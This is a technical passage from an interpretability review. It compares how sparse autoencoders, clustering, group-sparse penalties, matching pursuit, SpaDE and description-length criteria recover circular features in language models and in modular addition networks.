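In GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups by eye. Three contained circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among all the groups when scored by the two indices. In Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 atoms to its two nearest neighbours and dropped links with a similarity below 0.5, which gave about 2,700 groups. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found days and months again, but no other clear case. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

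A model does not necessarily use a circle found in its activations. GPT-2 has the circle of days but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", about the number expected from guessing. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, so Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affects the answers in those two models. They fitted a linear map from the activations at the day's name to a unit circle, moved the activation to the point for another day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation at that word.

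They also repeated the test in Mistral with the plane that the clustering had found at layer 8. On average, the new day's answer ended up 2.01 logits above the original answer, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the task. When applied two layers earlier, the clustered plane still gave 2.32, while the directly fitted one had almost no effect, so the plane from the autoencoder was more robust to the change of layer.

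The circle for the answer was harder to find, and appeared in layer 25 of Mistral only after Engels and colleagues subtracted everything that depended on the starting day alone or the number of days alone. Those two parts explained 81.9% of the variance. Adding a circle for the answer raised the total to 91.2%, and adding a circle for the difference between the two inputs raised it to 93.7%. The hidden layers of small addition networks also contain waves in both the sum and the difference of the inputs, so the same subtraction would be a sensible first step there.

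### Clustering the latents of an adding network

Engels and colleagues first tried their method on synthetic circles. An autoencoder with two latents, trained on one circle, kept both active and shifted the circle with its bias, like the code with one atom per wave described earlier. With ten latents, the atoms spread out around the circle, as Michaud and colleagues also found.

They then placed two circles in perpendicular planes and trained an autoencoder with 64 latents. Each active latent's atom lay almost exactly in one of the two planes, and clustering separated the circles perfectly. But each input came from only one circle, so an atom that mixed the circles would have been of little use. In modular addition, such atoms lower the sparsity penalty.

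We can work out what clustering would do with each kind of dictionary for the idealised activations used before, which have p = 113 and five perpendicular circles of radius 1.

If each frequency plane has m evenly spaced atoms, the cosine similarity is cos(2π/m) between neighbours and zero between atoms in different planes. At the threshold of 0.5 used for Mistral, six or more atoms per plane give exactly five groups, and each group reconstructs one circle.

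In the dictionary of signed Fourier axes, the 20 atoms lie along the positive and negative axes, so any two are perpendicular or opposite. The cosine atom for frequency 14 is no more similar to the sine atom for frequency 14 than to any atom for frequency 35. Clustering therefore can't group the atoms into planes at any similarity threshold, even though the dictionary is frequency-pure and has no splitting.

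**Element latents.** The similarity between two atoms depends only on the difference between their sums. If the threshold links sums that differ by d, all 113 latents end up in one group, because 113 is prime and steps of d lead from any sum to every other sum. If the threshold links no sums, each latent forms its own group, so no threshold gives five groups. In the 2023 transformer, sums that differ by 16 have a similarity of 0.52, so the Mistral setting would put all the latents into one group.

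That single group reconstructs the whole activation, but the next step might still show some circles. If the radii match the measured amplitudes, the first two principal components span the plane for frequency 42, and the next two span the plane for frequency 52. The three weaker frequencies would need components beyond the fifth. But principal component analysis of the raw activations would show the same circles, so the autoencoder would have added nothing.

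Changing the measure of similarity does not fix this. Bhalla and colleagues argue that similarity of direction may not be enough to identify a curved feature, so they group latents by how often they are active together. They fit an Ising model, which assigns each pair of latents a coupling strength to explain these joint activations. On synthetic mixtures of shapes, the couplings formed blocks that matched the true shapes. With element latents, exactly one latent is active at a time, so all pairs look alike and there are no blocks. With signed Fourier axes, the positive and negative halves of each wave are never active together, but a cosine latent and a sine latent of the same frequency are active together about as often as expected by chance. The couplings would therefore group the latents into ten lines instead of five planes.

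The definition of an irreducible feature also groups the five circles into a single ten-dimensional feature. If two parts of the activation were independent, the number of distinct activations would be the number of values of one part times the number of values of the other. There are 113 distinct activations, and 113 is prime, so one part would have to be constant. The network processes the frequencies separately, with most neurons each devoted to a single frequency, but the frequencies aren't statistically independent in its activations.

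Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on interventions, which they related to irreducible representations of groups. They set it aside because it requires a chosen set of prompts and so rules out unsupervised discovery. This matters less in modular addition, where a researcher can run every possible pair of inputs.

### Charging for blocks of latents

A group-sparse autoencoder divides its latents into blocks and penalizes the length of each block instead of the sum of its latents:

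½‖x − Σ_g D_g z_g‖² + λ Σ_g ‖z_g‖.

The vector z_g holds the latents in block g, which can be negative, and the columns of D_g are their atoms. We assume the atoms within a block are perpendicular. *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues, 2021) pairs this penalty with a "group ReLU" that shortens a block's vector by λ without changing its direction, or sets it to zero if its length is below λ.

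For one frequency plane, a block of two latents has the values a_k cos(2πkc/p) and a_k sin(2πkc/p), so its length is always a_k. Five such blocks have a total penalty of Σa_k. A frequency-pure dictionary needs 565 atoms to reach that value on every sum under the ordinary L1 penalty, but only ten under the group penalty. Rotating the two atoms within their plane doesn't change the group penalty, and adding more atoms to the plane doesn't lower it, so there is no longer an incentive to split a circle into more atoms.

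The group penalty does not remove the incentive to merge circles. As with L1, the total is at least ‖x‖, and a single active block reaches that minimum if its atoms span x. A dictionary with one block per sum therefore has a penalty of √(Σa_k²), the same as element latents. Fewer blocks are enough, because a plane can contain two activations. No third activation lies in that plane, so a group ReLU with a suitable threshold can activate the block for only those two sums.

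Even with only five blocks, the group penalty is lower for mixed planes than for frequency planes. If the circles have equal radii and the blocks divide the ten dimensions into perpendicular planes, the squared length of each block averages 1. The length is exactly 1 on every sum in a frequency plane but varies in a mixed plane. A varying length has a lower average than a constant one with the same mean square, so the frequency planes receive the largest penalty. For example, mixing two circles equally gives average block lengths of about 0.90.

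| Dictionary | Atoms | Active blocks | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five blocks, one per frequency plane | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Five blocks, each mixing all frequencies | 10 | 5 | about 4.5 |
| 57 blocks, each with at most two sums | 114 | 1 | 2.24 |

With the unequal amplitudes of the 2023 transformer, mixing still lowers the penalty by about 10%. The calculation suggests penalizing changes in a block's length instead. This would single out the frequency planes because, for that transformer's five frequencies, they are the only planes in which the length of x(c) never changes. In a pizza network, where the circles vary in size, a researcher would first have to average over pairs with the same sum.

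The convergence proof by Theodosis and colleagues is consistent with all of this. It assumes that each input contains a few blocks chosen at random, that different blocks are uncorrelated, and that the weights start close to the true ones. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, but the ones present in each input aren't chosen at random. Because the proof assumes that training starts near the true weights, it also can't show whether training would find them from a random start.

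Dalili and Mahdavi use blocks differently in their autoencoder, SASA, which keeps a fixed number of the longest blocks. It penalizes each block's weights rather than the latents, so a block can use fewer dimensions when a feature needs fewer. They prove that if each input contains a single feature, spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution assigns the whole feature to one block. They leave open the case of several features at once.

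On GPT-2 small, they compared 4,096 blocks of six latents with ordinary autoencoders of the same total size:

| Measure | SASA | Ordinary autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average absorption in ten concept families, such as weekdays | 23.9% | 46.4% or more |
| Accuracy in telling members of a family apart | 86.2% | 68.9% at best |
| Language-model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

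In Mistral 7B, one SASA block contained the complete ring of months. When Dalili and Mahdavi removed that block's subspace from the activation in prompts that called for a month, the probability of a month name fell from 86.1% to 40.9%.

SASA's training objective would do little to separate the frequencies in modular addition. If five blocks of two latents are all active, any division of the ten dimensions among them gives perfect reconstruction. If only some of the five can be active, blocks that mix frequencies reconstruct more than blocks that each hold one frequency, because the lengths of mixed blocks vary between inputs and the autoencoder keeps the longest. Wider blocks make it even easier to merge frequencies. With six latents per block, as in the GPT-2 experiment, 19 blocks could reconstruct all 113 sums exactly with one block active at a time.

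### Encoders that work differently

An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once, each from the same input. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses atoms one at a time:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual.
2. Choose the atom with the largest inner product with the residual.
3. Subtract the residual's projection onto that atom, and add the projection to the reconstruction.
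4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

After each step of matching pursuit, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, so the next atom has to capture something else. Costa and colleagues tested this on a synthetic hierarchy of 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders showed absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder avoided it but distorted the relations between siblings. Matching pursuit recovered both levels as long as siblings were not too similar. On four vision models, it also reconstructed activations better than the other types at the same sparsity.

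If the dictionary contained only single-plane atoms, with one for each sum in each plane, matching pursuit would remove the frequencies in order of strength. In the 2023 transformer, it would remove frequencies 42, 52, 41, 14 and 35, in that order, and finish in five steps. But if the dictionary also contained element latents, the first step would always choose one. With circles of radius 1, an element atom has an inner product of 2.24 with its activation, compared with at most 1 for a single-plane atom, and it leaves no residual. To favour the planes, the dictionary would have to be too small for element latents. The method would also need to choose whole planes instead of single atoms, and there would have to be some further reason not to mix planes.

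Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an encoder without the flat boundaries that limit ReLU latents. SpaDE also does not assume, as they say TopK does, that concepts differ in angle and need about the same number of latents. It compares the activation with a learned prototype for each latent, then turns the squared distances into weights with sparsemax, a function that makes the weights add up to 1 and sets most of them to zero. On synthetic clusters, SpaDE latents isolated a concept that ReLU and JumpReLU latents could not. SpaDE also tiled curved features in a small transformer trained on formal languages and in the vision model DINOv2.

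For the idealised activations of modular addition, distances give no information beyond inner products, because all the activations have the same length and the squared distance to a prototype is therefore a constant minus twice the inner product. If there is a prototype at each of the 113 activations, the nearest wrong prototype is at a squared distance of 4.82, so sparsemax activates only the right latent once the squared distances are multiplied by at least 0.21. SpaDE would therefore learn element latents very easily. Recovering the planes would require a separate sparsemax for each plane, and SpaDE has no way of finding the planes.

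### Which code is shortest

Description length offers another way to choose between dictionaries. *Interpretability as Compression*, by Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, treats an autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once and a code for every input. If L0 latents are active out of M, each with B bits of precision, the code for one input takes at most about

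L0 · (B + log₂ M) bits.

The first term covers the values, and the second covers which latents are active. On images of handwritten digits, the shortest code used pen strokes, while sparser codes used whole digits and denser ones used small dots.

Whole digits resemble element latents, which suggests that this criterion would favour waves in modular addition, but another result in *Interpretability as Compression* suggests that it might not. For two yes-or-no features, adding a latent for their combination shortens the code when the features are strongly correlated and lengthens it when they are not. The positions on the five circles determine one another completely, so adding element latents, which combine them, might shorten the code.

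The table gives the number of bits for an MLP with 512 neurons, using 7 bits for each stored or transmitted number. The last column is the total for sending the activation for every input pair once, assuming the activation depends only on the pair's sum.

| Code | Directions stored | Bits to store them | Bits per input | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten wave coordinates | 10 | 35,840 | 70 | 930,000 |
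| Five angles, one per circle | 10 | 35,840 | 34 | 471,000 |
| Element latents | 113 | 404,992 | 6.8 | 492,000 |
| The sum, with the waves computed from it | 10 | 35,840 | 6.8 | 123,000 |

An autoencoder's linear decoder needs all ten wave coordinates. Encoding these coordinates takes fewer total bits for a small number of inputs, but after about 5,800 inputs the code that uses element latents is shorter. The element code needs no bits for the latent's value because that value is always the same.

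The result changes if the decoder is designed to place each pair of coordinates on a circle. It then needs only one angle per pair, which takes one of 113 values, and the Fourier directions have a slightly shorter description than the full set of pairs. If the five frequencies are also built in, the decoder can compute every angle from the sum. The total description length is then a quarter of that for element latents, because the frequencies and radii take well under 100 bits and the formula is short. Description length therefore clearly favours the Fourier account, but only if the decoder can compute sines and cosines. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey exclude most nonlinear decoders so that they can interpret each latent separately and add up the explanations.

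### What researchers have run

None of these methods appears to have been run on a network trained on group arithmetic. Engels and colleagues came closest, because adding days is addition modulo 7 and adding months is addition modulo 12, but their models and autoencoders learned from ordinary text. The Local Interaction Basis has been tested on networks trained on group arithmetic, but it looks for single directions and isn't sparse.

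Clustering would be the easiest of these methods to try, since it needs only an already trained autoencoder. Xu's has 512 latents for each network, few enough to compare every pair of atoms in seconds. If the latents tile separate circles, they should form one group per key frequency. A single group, or hundreds of isolated latents, would be harder to interpret, because element latents, signed Fourier axes and mixed axes can each produce one of those results. A researcher would then have to measure the atoms' purity and the latents' frequency shares to distinguish these three cases.
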